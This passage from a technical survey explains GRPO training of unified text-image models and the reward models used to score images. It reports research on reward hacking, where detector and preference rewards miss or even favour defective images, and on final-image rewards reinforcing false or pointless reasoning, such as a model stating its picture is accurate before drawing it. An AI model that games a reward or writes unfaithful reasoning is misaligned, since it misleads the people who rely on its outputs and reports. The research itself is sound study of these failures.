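| Nothing (Janus-Pro) | 0.636 | 0.494 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 6.98 |
| Plan only | 0.808 | 0.722 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 8.18 |
| Image tokens only | 0.775 | 0.745 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 6.26 |
| Plan and image tokens | 0.813 | 0.724 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 8.20 |

The plan matters most when the prompt requires knowledge. One prompt asks for the flower grown in the country where Amsterdam is. Janus-Pro fails to draw it, while T2I-R1 first writes that the flower is a tulip and then draws one. For colour and texture, training only the image tokens does nearly as well or slightly better, but it makes the images less varied, whereas different plans lead to different pictures.

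These results don't include Janus-Pro drawing from an untrained plan, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from training the plan rather than just having one. During its original training, Bagel learned to reason before drawing. Huang and colleagues report that turning this reasoning on raises its WISE score from 0.52 to 0.70 without any reinforcement learning. Some of the increase in T2I-R1's overall WISE score, from 0.35 to 0.54, may likewise come from just writing a plan.

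### How image tokens differ from words

Long training runs can damage an autoregressive image model, even though the objective carries over. In *STAGE*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained Janus-Pro with the GenEval checks as the reward, and the model gradually lost its ability to draw things it used to draw well, such as bicycles. They trace this to two problems.

The first is contradictory gradients. Suppose the prompt is for three birds in a blue sky, and one image in the group has three birds while another has two. The sky is nearly the same in both. Its tokens may have different numbers in each image, but their embeddings, the vectors that the decoder receives, are almost identical. GRPO makes the sky tokens of the first image more likely and those of the second less likely, so it pushes the model in opposite directions on a part of the picture that had no effect on the score.

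STAGE compares each token's embedding with those at the same position in the images whose advantages have the opposite sign. Where the embeddings are similar, it shrinks the token's advantage and strengthens the KL penalty. In the example, most of the update then applies to the tokens that depict the birds.

The second problem is unstable entropy. GenEval gives full marks to any image with the right objects, so very different images often get the same score. Ma and colleagues found that the randomness of the model's choices then swung up and down during training, and the KL penalty grew quickly. They added a bonus for the top-scoring images in each group:

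$$R_i^{\text{bonus}}=\frac{0.4}{1+(\mathcal{H}_{\text{ref}}-\mathcal{H}_\theta)^2}$$

The two 𝓗 terms are the average entropy of the reference model and of the model in training, both measured on that image's tokens. The bonus is the full 0.4 if the two match and 0.2 if they differ by 1. When every image in a group passes the checks, their rewards differ only in this bonus. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so even small differences in the bonus train the model at full strength to stay about as random as the reference model.

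Plain GRPO raised Janus-Pro's GenEval score from 0.78 to 0.86, and the two changes together raised it to 0.88. The difference is larger on tests that the reward didn't cover. Plain GRPO improved counting on GenEval from 0.56 to 0.82 but left the T2I-CompBench counting score at 0.44, so much of what it learned about counting was specific to GenEval. STAGE also reached 0.82 on GenEval counting, but it raised the T2I-CompBench counting score to 0.53. The ImageReward score fell from 0.76 to 0.67 under plain GRPO and rose to 0.80 under STAGE.

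The benefit of Ma and colleagues' method depends on the reward. When they trained with a mixture of rewards like T2I-R1's and without the entropy bonus, plain GRPO scored 0.783 for colour on T2I-CompBench and their method scored 0.784. A reward that gives different images different scores seems to avoid much of the problem that their method addresses.

### Estimating probabilities in a masked model

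Some unified models generate tokens in no fixed order. MMaDA, a masked discrete diffusion model, starts with every output token hidden and fills in several at each step. According to the survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), MMaDA uses the same probabilistic formulation for text and images and is trained on long written reasoning before reinforcement learning.

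Masked models have no simple token probabilities for GRPO to use. An autoregressive model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole output. A masked model could have produced the same output by revealing its tokens in a huge number of orders, and adding up the probabilities of all of them is impractical.

MMaDA's UniGRPO, which is unrelated to ByteDance's later method of the same name, estimates the probabilities instead. It leaves the whole question visible, hides a random share of the finished answer, and has the model predict the hidden tokens (*MMaDA*, 2025). The probabilities the model assigns to the original tokens then go into the usual GRPO objective. For a 100-token answer, one iteration might hide 60 tokens and use their probabilities, while the next might hide 20.

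Varying the share of hidden tokens matters because most of the output is hidden early in generation and most of it is visible later. *MMaDA* argues that diff-GRPO, an earlier method for masked language models, trains too little of this process and risks making the model closer to a single-step predictor. Varied masks cover more of the process, but the token probabilities are still estimates. Two masks can give different probabilities for the same token, which adds noise to the update.

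### Reasoning in words, drawing by flow matching

Bagel writes text token by token but draws by flow matching. GRPO can treat the two as a single run in which each token and each denoising step counts as one step. The model reads the prompt, writes its reasoning, and then removes noise from an image while attending to both. The only reward is the score of the finished image. If that image has an advantage of 1.34, the same 1.34 applies to every token of the reasoning and to every denoising step in training.

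The text steps have token probabilities and the image steps have Gaussian densities, so each kind keeps its own version of the clipped objective. Training maximises a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{J}=\mathcal{J}_{\text{text}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{image}}$$

The text term averages over tokens, and the image term averages over the denoising steps that have added noise. Without this averaging, text would make up almost all of the training objective for a run with hundreds of tokens and three trained denoising steps.

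*UniGRPO*, the ByteDance method (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), sets λ to 1. The two parts of the model can still change by different amounts, because the learning rate for the image part was 30 times that for the text part. *AlphaGRPO* (Huang and colleagues) uses the same kind of sum, but puts the weight on the text term and sets it to 0.2.

#### Training one part or both

Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned Bagel on ByteDance's own data, because the released version followed instructions poorly and its images looked artificial. They then trained it with groups of 24 images at 1024-by-1024 resolution. The reward came from a vision-language model trained on people's preferences to judge how well an image matches its prompt. They tested the result with GenEval and an internal alignment test of 150 prompts, in which another vision-language model checks each image against a list of points.

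| What GRPO trained | Reasoning | Internal alignment test | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fine-tuned Bagel) | Off | 0.7486 | 0.83 |
| Nothing (fine-tuned Bagel) | On | 0.7769 | 0.82 |
| Image part only | Off | 0.8112 | 0.88 |
| Image part only | On | 0.8208 | 0.86 |
| Text part only | On | 0.8078 | 0.88 |
| Both parts | On | 0.8381 | 0.90 |

Training both the text and image parts gave the best score on each test. The lead over training only the image part is 0.017 on the internal test, which is small for 150 prompts, but the GenEval categories help explain the lead. Before GRPO, turning reasoning on improved object position from 0.58 to 0.68 but lowered counting from 0.83 to 0.63. Training only the image part raised counting to 0.76, while training only the text part raised it to 0.87, so the text the model wrote caused much of the drop. Training both parts raised counting to 0.91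 and position to 0.73.

The best result without reasoning scored slightly higher on counting, at 0.93, but only 0.60 on position. Joint training therefore kept the benefit of reasoning for layout while removing most of its harm to counting.

#### Why ByteDance's version leaves out guidance

Classifier-free guidance doubles the number of network runs at each denoising step. Image editing needs at least three runs per step, because the source image is a second condition. A model that alternates between text and images over several rounds must also keep a separate version of the context for each condition, and training has to send gradients through all of these versions.

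Liu and colleagues therefore train without guidance, so that each run is a single unbranched sequence. Removing guidance normally makes images follow the prompt less closely, but the reward measures how closely they follow it, so training can recover the lost accuracy by adjusting the weights. In a test on the original Bagel at 512-by-512 resolution, rewards during training were higher with guidance. But when they evaluated both versions with guidance, the one trained without it did as well or better.

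This supports leaving guidance out of training but not out of inference, since the evaluation still applied it. Joint training can also work with guidance. Huang and colleagues kept it on throughout AlphaGRPO's training, which required extra computation. ByteDance's version also replaces the usual KL penalty with a penalty on changes in the predicted velocity.

### Correcting a first draft

AlphaGRPO uses the same combined run for a second task, which Huang and colleagues call self-reflective refinement. The model receives a prompt and an image it has already made, writes down what is wrong with the image, and draws a new one. Unlike ByteDance's version, AlphaGRPO starts from the released Bagel with no fine-tuning stage.

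The wording of the instruction can affect whether the model finds mistakes. Huang and colleagues gave Bagel a picture of a hand holding scissors, with a shadow in the wrong place. When they asked it to check the picture against the prompt, Bagel answered that the picture was accurate. When they told it that the picture contained mistakes and asked it to name them, it identified the shadow. They use the second kind of instruction in training. This could lead a model to invent faults in a good picture, but training always starts from the lowest-scoring image in a group, which is likely to have real faults.

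#### The rule for failed refinements

GRPO can reinforce a refinement that makes the image worse, because it compares each refinement only with the others in its group. Suppose the first image scored 0.6 and four refinements score 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. Their mean is 0.475, so the refinement that scored 0.5 has a positive normalized advantage of about 0.17, even though it scored lower than the first image.

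AlphaGRPO gives every refinement that fails to beat the first image the lowest reward in the group. The rewards become 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7, and the advantages become about −0.58 for the three failures and 1.73 for the success. If all the refinements fail, their rewards are equal and the group has no effect on the model.

With this rule, the score for long prompts on TIIF-Bench, a test of how well images follow instructions, rose from 77.8 to 79.5, and the GenEval score from 83.7 to 84.2.

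#### What refinement training improved

Training hardly changed the model's first drafts on GenEval, which scored 84.2 compared with 84.0 for Bagel, but it improved the model's corrections more. Before training, Bagel gained 2.3 points on GenEval by refining its own images, and refinement didn't help with long TIIF-Bench prompts. After training, refinement added 4.0 points on GenEval and 3.7 on the long prompts, although the model has to draw each picture twice to get these gains.

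The training also improved image editing, although the data contained no editing examples. On GEdit, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 scores edited images out of 10, Bagel's overall score rose from 6.52 to 6.85 with AlphaGRPO training on ordinary text-to-image prompts with reasoning, and to 7.08 with refinement training. Refinement may help more because, like editing, it requires the model to work out what to change in an image and draw a new version.

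Much of the gain seems to be in how the pictures look. The visual quality part of the score rose by 0.63, while the part for carrying out the requested edit rose by 0.31. The training reward also didn't measure whether a refinement kept the rest of the original image, which Huang and colleagues list as future work.

### Separate language and image models

The same idea works when the planner and the image generator are different networks. Each network can then have its own reward or training schedule.

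Kou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Then-Generate*, applied DualGRPO to Qwen-Image, whose text encoder is Qwen2.5-VL. Normally this encoder only converts the prompt into internal representations for the generator. They made it first reason about the prompt and rewrite it. They fine-tuned the encoder on examples that Google's Gemini 2.5 produced from 7,000 prompts, then trained both the encoder and the generator with GRPO.

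DualGRPO samples several plans for each prompt and several images for each plan. A plan's reward is the average score of its images for matching the prompt's meaning, and GRPO compares this reward with those of the other plans. Averaging makes a good plan less likely to lose credit because of one badly drawn image. With four images per plan, it halves the random variation that comes from drawing. An image's reward also counts beauty and physical plausibility, and GRPO compares it only with the rewards of images from the same plan, so an image gets no credit for coming from a better plan.

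On WISE, Qwen-Image scored 0.61 by itself, 0.65 with untrained reasoning, 0.74 after fine-tuning to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, and 0.79 after GRPO. Fine-tuning thus contributed more than GRPO did. GRPO without fine-tuning reached 0.70. In image editing, the stage that helped more depended on the benchmark. On RISEBench, fine-tuning raised the score from 8.9 to 20.2 and GRPO added 3.7 points, while on UniREditBench fine-tuning added 4.6 points and GRPO another 7.6.

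*PromptRL* (2026) jointly trains a flow-matching generator and a language model that rewrites its prompts. Training the generator alone with twice the computation reached 0.93 on GenEval, but did worse than joint training on every measure. According to the paper, this is because the generator's images become too similar for it to explore new options and because it overfits to the wording of the prompts, which varied rewrites help to prevent. The two models also adapt to each other. The rewriter improved other generators, but less than rewriters trained for those generators did.

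SepGRPO, the method in *ThinkGen* (2025), freezes one network while training the other, then swaps them. In their survey of GRPO, Liu and colleagues describe this as a way to avoid the instability of changing two large models together. The model's written reasoning became longer as its reward rose. Alternating makes each stage simpler, but the frozen network can't adjust to the other's changes until its next turn.

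Liu, Ye and colleagues argue that DualGRPO's branching doesn't suit models that alternate between text and images many times. With five plans and four images per plan, the first round needs 20 images. If each image then led to five new texts with four images each, the second round would need 400. A single unbranched run avoids this growth, but loses the separate comparisons used to distinguish a good plan from a lucky drawing.

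### Longer sequences of text and images

In all the methods so far, the image is the final product. A model can also draw intermediate images to help it reason, for example by marking part of a picture before answering a question about it. *Bridging Interleaved Multi-Modal Reasoning as a Unified Decision Process* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BRAID, a method that trains Bagel to alternate between text and images before giving a final written answer.

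BRAID treats each stretch of text and each image as a separate turn, and all turns share an advantage based on the final answer. It trains the text turns with GRPO and the image turns with DiffusionNFT, the forward-process method. DiffusionNFT's loss requires a value between 0 and 1, so BRAID converts each advantage to that range.

This pairing trained successfully, but training collapsed in ByteDance's experiments when Liu, Ye and colleagues combined GRPO for text with FPO, another forward-process method, for images. The tasks and rewards differ too much between the two studies to identify the cause, but the BRAID result shows that forward-process training can work alongside GRPO for text.

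A reward at the end of a long run is a poor measure of any single image in it. BRAID therefore also has GPT-5.2 score each intermediate image on four points: whether it carries out the intended operation, is coherent, helps with the answer, and might mislead. BRAID computes a separate advantage from each score and applies the sum only to the image turns.

The average accuracy over seven benchmarks of spatial reasoning and visual perception shows how much each part adds:

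| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bagel | 59.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.0% |
| Then GRPO on text only | 62.1% |
| Then text and images, rewarded for the final answer | 62.7% |
| Then text and images, with scores for each image | 65.2% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that training the images is the more important of their two additions, because removing it lowers accuracy the most. But removing it also makes the image scores useless. A comparison of successive rows in the table suggests that training the images on the final answer alone added only 0.6 points, while scoring each image added 2.5. Some of the 2.5-point gain may come from the knowledge of GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than Bagel.

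### Can a good image reward bad reasoning?

When the final image determines the advantage of every word before it, training can reinforce false or pointless reasoning. Whether this happens consistently depends on how the reasoning affects the image.

GRPO can correct a mistake in the plan if the mistake spoils the image. Before GRPO training, Kou and colleagues' model sometimes named dumplings as the traditional food of the Dragon Boat Festival. Images of dumplings scored badly, and such errors became rarer. A mistake that has no effect on the image appears in good and bad runs alike, so its advantages are positive about as often as negative, and GRPO does not consistently discourage it. GRPO will also reinforce a false statement that happens to improve the image.

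The reasoning that Liu, Ye and colleagues print from their trained model includes false but harmless statements. Given a prompt about a boy holding a piece of wood while a girl draws on it, the model wrote that the picture showed this accurately and that "no alterations are necessary", although it had not yet drawn anything. It then gave a useful description in a rewritten prompt. Liu and colleagues present these examples as focused reasoning that guides the image. The rewritten prompts fit that account, but the sentences before them read more like a check on an existing picture, and the image reward gave no incentive to remove them.

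A similar problem occurs when the final answer is text. Hu and colleagues compared BRAID with its two reduced versions on a visual search question, and all three answered correctly. But the version without image training drew distorted pictures and described things that weren't there, and the version without image scores added invented details. A reward based only on the answer would have been the same for all three runs.

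DualGRPO's averaging only partly solves this. It reduces the chance that a poor plan gets credit from one lucky drawing, but a plan with a harmless error will keep producing good images however many the model draws. AlphaGRPO subtracts 0.5 from the reward when the model formats its reasoning incorrectly. The lower advantage also applies to the image, so a good image can lose credit because of a misplaced tag in the reasoning.

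Liu, Ye and colleagues recognise that a model may draw well despite flawed reasoning, and suggest rewarding the intermediate steps, but they don't measure how often this happens. One could find out by removing or correcting a flawed sentence and redrawing the image from the same noise. If the picture stays the same, the sentence had no effect on it, and the credit the sentence received in training was uninformative.

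## What do the rewards for images measure?

The reward largely determines what a model learns from GRPO. For images, the reward usually comes from another neural network, which detects some faults and misses others.

### Two meanings of "VQA"

This training uses visual question answering (VQA) in two ways, and papers use the same name for both. Huang and colleagues print an AlphaGRPO prompt, "Three camels and six clouds", that can illustrate each.

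An understanding reward scores the model's answer to a question about an existing picture. For example, the trainer shows the model a photograph with three camels and six clouds and asks how many clouds there are. The dataset supplies the correct answer, so the reward is 1 if the model writes "six" and 0 if it writes another number. The update then changes how likely the model is to write that answer. Benchmarks such as MMMU also measure visual question answering (VQA) accuracy by comparing the model's answers with known correct ones.

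For a generation reward, the model draws a picture from a prompt, such as one that asks for six clouds. A separate vision-language model, the judge, receives the picture with the question "Are there six clouds?" The desired answer is always "yes", because the question restates the prompt. If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" a probability of 0.1, the reward for that question is 0.9. The update changes how likely the model is to draw that picture, while the judge stays frozen.

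A rise in this second reward is therefore no evidence that the model has become better at answering questions. The judge's VQA accuracy limits how reliable the reward can be, and in some methods the model being trained is also the judge.

### Similarity scores

The simplest image reward comes from CLIP, a pair of encoders that turn text and images into vectors. They are trained to give matching captions and images similar vectors. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) defines CLIPScore as the cosine similarity between the text and image vectors. It works for any prompt and takes little computation.

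Its weakness is that each encoder compresses its whole input into one vector before the comparison, and that vector preserves a caption's words better than their order. "A black mug with red liquid" and "a red mug with black liquid" contain the same words, so their vectors can be close even though the pictures should differ.

### Preference models

A preference model learns from people's choices between two images made for the same prompt. It gives each image a score *r*, and the difference between the scores sets the predicted chance that people prefer the first:

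$$P(x_1 \succ x_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

An image that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and equal scores give each image a 50% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. GRPO then uses each image's score as its reward.

PickScore is a version of CLIP fine-tuned in this way. Its score is the inner product of the text and image vectors, multiplied by a learned constant. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected the data through a web application where people typed their own prompts, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The training set had 583,747 comparisons from 4,375 users. PickScore predicted the users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guessing. The experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers,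 and they had to predict other people's choices without knowing what each user had in mind.

The other common preference models differ in their networks and annotation methods. *ImageReward* (2023) uses 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts. Its annotators rated each image for alignment with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking the images. The model builds on BLIP, so image and text features interact before the model produces a score. HPSv2 is another fine-tuned CLIP, trained on about 798,000 choices.

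*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaces CLIP with a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. The team gathered 1.17 million comparisons, many with 9 to 19 annotators per pair, and asked people to weigh beauty, match to the prompt and overall coherence. The model outputs a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single score, to account for uncertainty about pairs on which people disagree. On the team's own test set, it reached 76.9% accuracy, compared with 76.3% using the ordinary loss and 63.5% for a version built on CLIP, so most of the improvement came from the larger network.

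#### What a preference score misses

All these scores combine an image's attractiveness with how well it matches the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore sometimes chose a prettier image over a more faithful one. To separate the two qualities, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, had each reward model score the same image with a correct caption and with an incorrect one. The model had to score the correct caption higher. The image's attractiveness can't help it do so, because the image is the same for both captions.

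The table gives each model's accuracy, where chance is 50%. The first column is for the ordinary task of predicting people's choices, using ImageReward's test set. The other columns cover which object has which role or attribute (Winoground), where objects are (WhatsUp) and how many there are (the counting part of CVBench).

| Reward model | Human choices | Arrangement | Position | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
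| CLIP | 57.1 | 55.4 | 48.9 | 57.8 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 56.8 | 52.0 | 55.6 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 54.6 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 56.2 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no preference training | 56.6 | 83.4 | 97.0 | 70.5 |

The four older models score close to chance on all three skills. They are much better at detecting a wrong or extra object, with accuracies of 81% to 96% when the false caption adds something that isn't in the picture. PickScore can therefore reward a model for drawing a cat and a dog, but can hardly reward it for putting the cat on the left.

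HPSv3 is stronger, but still well below the general vision-language model in the last row. Su and colleagues treat HPSv3 as trained from that model and conclude that preference training weakened its visual skills. Ma and colleagues say HPSv3 was trained from the older Qwen2-VL-7B, so part of the gap may come from the difference between the two Qwen models. But Su and colleagues saw a similar decline when they trained Qwen3-2B on human preferences, and updating fewer of its weights barely reduced the decline.

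They attribute this to the data, because the two images in a preference pair usually differ in style and flaws as well as in content, so a model can predict the choice without checking the content. To fix this, they converted VQA datasets into pairs with one image and two captions, and mixed about 37,000 of these pairs with 120,000 ordinary comparisons. The resulting reward model predicted human choices about as well as HPSv3 (66.3%), and training image generators on it gave higher GenEval scores than training on the other rewards they tried.

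Preference models are also less accurate outside their own data. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) measured HPSv3's accuracy at 74.0% on its own test set but 59.4% on MMRB2, a benchmark of image pairs from other sources. ImageReward's accuracy on MMRB2 was 53.0%. These weaknesses affect training. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026), training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 alone raised the HPSv3 score by 33% but lowered a separate measure of faithfulness to the prompt by about 14%.

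### Rules applied to detectors and text readers

A rule can check some prompts more directly. For Flow-GRPO's GenEval task, Liu and colleagues calculated the reward from what GenEval's object detectors found. For counting, it is

$$r=1-\frac{|N_{\text{gen}}-N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}}$$

where *N*_ref is the number of objects in the prompt and *N*_gen is the number the detector finds. If the prompt asks for three birds, a picture with three earns 1, and a picture with two or four earns 0.67. For position and colour, the model gets part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest if their position or colour is also right.

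For text inside the picture, the reward compares the words that appear with the words in the prompt:

$$r=\max\!\left(1-\frac{N_e}{N_{\text{ref}}},\,0\right)$$

*N*_e is the edit distance, the smallest number of character changes that turns one text into the other, and *N*_ref is now the number of characters the prompt asked for. A sign that should say LONDON but says LONDEN needs one change in six characters, so it earns 0.83. Both formulas give partial credit, so under GRPO a near miss scores higher than a complete failure even when no image in the group is fully correct.

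These rules need prompts with known contents, which Liu and colleagues generated from templates. The rules also don't measure anything the formula leaves out, so a bird with three wings still counts as a bird if the detector recognises it.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, measured this blind spot with 202 pairs of images. Each pair had one image without visible defects and one with defects such as distorted objects. A reward based on Grounding DINO, an object detector, gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. It scored the clean image higher in 46 pairs and the defective one higher in 13. HPS gave no ties, but it scored the clean image higher in only 108 pairs and the defective one higher in 94.

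In GRPO, a tie leaves the defect uncorrected, while a wrong preference reinforces it. The detector was right in 78% of the pairs it could separate, compared with 53% for HPS, so the detector gives fewer but more reliable signals about defects. ImageReward did best among the existing rewards, preferring the clean image 133 times and the defective one 62 times.

### Vision-language judges with one overall score

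A vision-language model can judge images for prompts that no rule covers. The most direct way is to ask it for a score. VIEScore prompts a general model, with no further training, to rate the image from 0 to 10. This method gave both of Huang and colleagues' tree-and-bench pictures the same score, 0.848.

UnifiedReward is instead a vision-language model fine-tuned to produce scores. *Faster and Better Alignment for Flow Matching Models via Step-aware Advantages* (2026) describes it as jointly learning to interpret and assess images, so that progress in one task helps the other. It shares the problems of other overall scores. It tied on 92 of the 202 pairs in Hong and colleagues' test, and *AutoRubric-T2I* measured its accuracy on MMRB2 at 59.8%, about the same as HPSv3's. Its developers have since released UnifiedReward-Think and UnifiedReward-Flex, which both beat the plain version on every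 text-to-image benchmark reported in *RubricRM* (2026).

A judge can also give a score without writing a number. *RewardDance* (2025) uses the probability that the judge assigns to the token "yes", which suits a model trained to predict the next token. Rewards improved as the judge grew from 1 to 26 billion parameters, and again when it received task instructions and reference examples and could reason in writing. Better rewards led to better images and videos.

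Su and colleagues calculated the last row of their table in a similar way, by asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether the picture was a good image of the caption and taking the probability of "yes". The model reliably recognised what was in the picture but predicted people's choices only slightly better than chance.

### Specific questions: AlphaGRPO's reward

Huang and colleagues split the prompt into many small questions and ask the judge each one separately. They call the result a decompositional verifiable reward. A language model writes the questions in two sets before training starts.

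The semantic questions check whether the picture matches the content of the prompt, including the objects, their number, attributes and positions, and any text. For "A blue ship moves through the sky", the questions are whether there is a ship, whether it is blue, and whether it is moving through the sky. The quality questions check how well the picture shows those things. For the ship, one question is whether the hull has a plausible structure, and another is whether the lighting on the ship matches the sky. The language model has instructions to turn abstract words into visible evidence, so "Is the coffee hot?" becomes "Is there steam rising from the cup?"

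During training, the judge, Qwen3-VL, answers every question about every image. The score for question *k* is the probability of "yes" as a share of the two possible answers:

$$v_k=\frac{P_{\text{yes}}}{P_{\text{yes}}+P_{\text{no}}}$$

If the judge gives "yes" 0.6, "no" 0.2 and other tokens the remaining 0.2, the score is 0.75. The reward is the geometric mean of the average semantic score and the average quality score:

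$$r=\sqrt{\bar v_{\text{sem}}\cdot\bar v_{\text{qua}}}$$

Suppose the three semantic scores for the ship are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.20, with the last one low because the ship is floating on water. Their average is 0.71. If the average quality score is 0.90, the reward is the geometric mean of the two averages, about 0.80. The geometric mean penalises a picture that fails badly on either semantics or quality. For example, averages of 0.9 and 0.1 give a reward of 0.30, where an ordinary mean would give 0.50.

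Within each set, though, the score is an ordinary average. If a picture fails one of ten semantic questions and is otherwise perfect, its reward drops only from 1 to 0.95. GRPO can still learn from a gap this small, but noise in the other answers can easily hide it.

#### Which parts of the design matter

The specific question that distinguished the tree-and-bench pictures (0.592 against 0.914) changed both what the judge had to answer and how it answered. Huang and colleagues' later experiments on Bagel separate these two changes.

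Training with probabilities as rewards raised Bagel's GenEval score from 84.0 to 85.1, while training with yes-or-no scores of 1 and 0 left it at 84.0. Probabilities let GRPO rank two images that would both get a "yes". The number of questions mattered more. When a language model merged each prompt's questions into at most ten, GenEval fell to 81.1, below the untrained model. Merging lowered the position score from 74.3 to 63.0 and the counting score from 82.5 to 71.8. A merged question covers several requirements, so its answer gives little information about which one the image failed to meet.

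The quality questions made almost no difference on GenEval (87.4 with them and 87.3 without, at a higher resolution) but added about two points on TIIF-Bench.

The training GPUs spent almost no time waiting for scores, even though the judge answered dozens of questions per image. Each question added only about 20 input tokens and one output token, and the judge reused its processing of the image. One GPU in every eight ran the judge while the others generated images and trained the model.

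#### The comparison on Bagel

Huang and colleagues also trained Bagel on three rival rewards. VIEScore used the same judge as their own reward.

| Reward used in training | TIIF-Bench, short prompts | TIIF-Bench, long prompts | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Bagel) | 75.2 | 78.6 | 84.0 |
| HPSv3 | 78.5 | 77.1 | 83.4 |
| UnifiedReward | 79.2 | 77.3 | 83.7 |
| VIEScore | 79.1 | 77.9 | 81.7 |
| Specific questions | 78.9 | 79.5 | 85.1 |

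Only the question-based reward improved all three scores. The other rewards all improved the score for short prompts, and UnifiedReward did slightly better there than the questions, but they all lowered GenEval and the score for long prompts. The drops of 0.6 points for HPSv3 and 0.3 for UnifiedReward are small. The 3.4-point difference between VIEScore and the specific questions is more convincing, because both used the same judge and differed only in how the judge was asked.

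Huang and colleagues designed the reward that performed best, and they modelled their training prompts on TIIF-Bench's categories. The result also depends on the model. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore raised GenEval from 79.8 to 80.4, VIEScore raised it to 82.9, and the reward based on specific questions raised it to 86.0. The question-based reward performed best on both models, but the other rewards lowered GenEval only on Bagel.

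People also preferred AlphaGRPO's images to Bagel's, but by a smaller margin than the reward showed. Three annotators compared images from the two for 200 prompts written by real users. They preferred AlphaGRPO in 40.5% of cases and Bagel in 30.5%, with the rest tied. Under the reward, AlphaGRPO won by 51.3% to 34.7%. On visual quality alone, the annotators preferred AlphaGRPO by only 43% to 39%.

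### How reliable are the answers?

Ban and colleagues compared judge models with a human annotator on 1,810 yes-or-no questions about 100 generated images. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the annotator on 93.0% of the questions, and Qwen3.5-27B, which the team used for training, agreed on 91.9%. At about 18 questions per image, Qwen3.5-27B gets one or two wrong for a typical image. Averaging the answers limits the effect of any one mistake on the reward, but when two images differ in only one detail, a mistake about that detail can reverse their order.

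Scores can also be misleading when one question depends on another. If a picture contains no ship but does contain a blue boat shed, a judge may answer "yes" to "Is the ship blue?" Ban and colleagues therefore arrange the questions in a graph. If the answer to "Is there a ship?" is no, every question about the ship's colour or position scores zero. AlphaGRPO's formula has no such rule. In Ban and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 3 Flash judged images from a model trained without the rule against images from one trained with it, and the model without the rule won 45.8% of the comparisons. Replacing the questions written for each prompt with a fixed list of 15 general ones also made the results worse.

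Questions were less useful for judging beauty. When Ban and colleagues replaced PickScore with a list of questions about aesthetics, the results were slightly worse and training took about ten times as much computation. Training on the faithfulness questions alone raised the faithfulness score by 8% but did not raise PickScore or HPSv3. This fits Su and colleagues' finding that a general judge can identify what is in a picture without being able to predict which picture people will like, and it is a reason to combine faithfulness questions with preference scores.

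## How are several image rewards combined in one update?

Trainers often score each image with several rewards because an attractive image can still fail to match the prompt. GRPO needs a single advantage per image, so the trainer has to merge the scores at some point before the update. How the trainer merges them largely determines how much each reward affects the update.

### The same four images under different rules

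Suppose a model generates four images for one prompt. A preference model scores them 0.27, 0.28, 0.29 and 0.30. An object detector gives them 0, 1, 0 and 1, where 1 means the right objects are present. The last three columns show the advantages under three ways of merging the scores.

| Image | Preference | Detector | Add, then normalise | Normalise, then add | Multiply, then normalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
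| 1 | 0.27 | 0 | −1.02 | −2.34 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0 | −0.98 | −0.55 | −1.00 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 1 | 1.02 | 2.34 | 1.07 |

Adding the rewards before normalizing gives totals of 0.27, 1.28, 0.29 and 1.30, so the differences come almost entirely from the detector score. After normalization, images 2 and 4 are only 0.04 apart. This rule treats a point of preference as equal to a point of detector score, although the two scales are unrelated. A preference gap of 0.02 isn't trivial, since the whole gain was 0.068 when Xue and colleagues trained FLUX on HPS alone.

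Normalising the rewards before adding them turns the preference scores into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 and the detector scores into −1, 1, −1 and 1. Image 4's total is now 1.79 higher than image 2's. This assumes that one standard deviation within the group is worth the same for every reward, regardless of how different the images look.

Multiplying the rewards gives every image that fails the detector a zero, so preference matters only among the images that pass. A geometric mean, which AlphaGRPO uses to combine its semantic and quality scores, gives almost the same advantages here (−1.00, 0.97, −1.00 and 1.03). Under both rules, the same percentage change in either reward has the same effect on the combined score. Both also require non-negative rewards, because multiplying two negative scores would give a bad image a positive score.

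Another option is to set a minimum for one reward and maximise the other among the images that reach it. With a detector that gives only 0 or 1, this is the same as multiplying. With a graded detector and a minimum of 0.5, images scoring 0.6 and 0.9 would both pass and be ranked by preference alone. The rule assumes that a high preference score can't make up for missing the minimum. The result depends heavily on which reward gets the minimum. If the trainer required a preference score of 0.28 and maximised the detector score, images 2 and 4 would tie.

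The trainer can also use one reward at a time instead of merging them, alternating between prompts or between stages of training. Each reward's relative weight then depends on how many prompts or steps it gets. This suits a reward that applies only to some prompts, such as accuracy at writing words in the picture. The weakness is that the model can forget what it learned from earlier rewards. *MARBLE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that DiffusionNFT's combined model went through hand-designed stages of 800, 300, 200 and 100 iterations, and notes that such schedules often have to return to earlier rewards.

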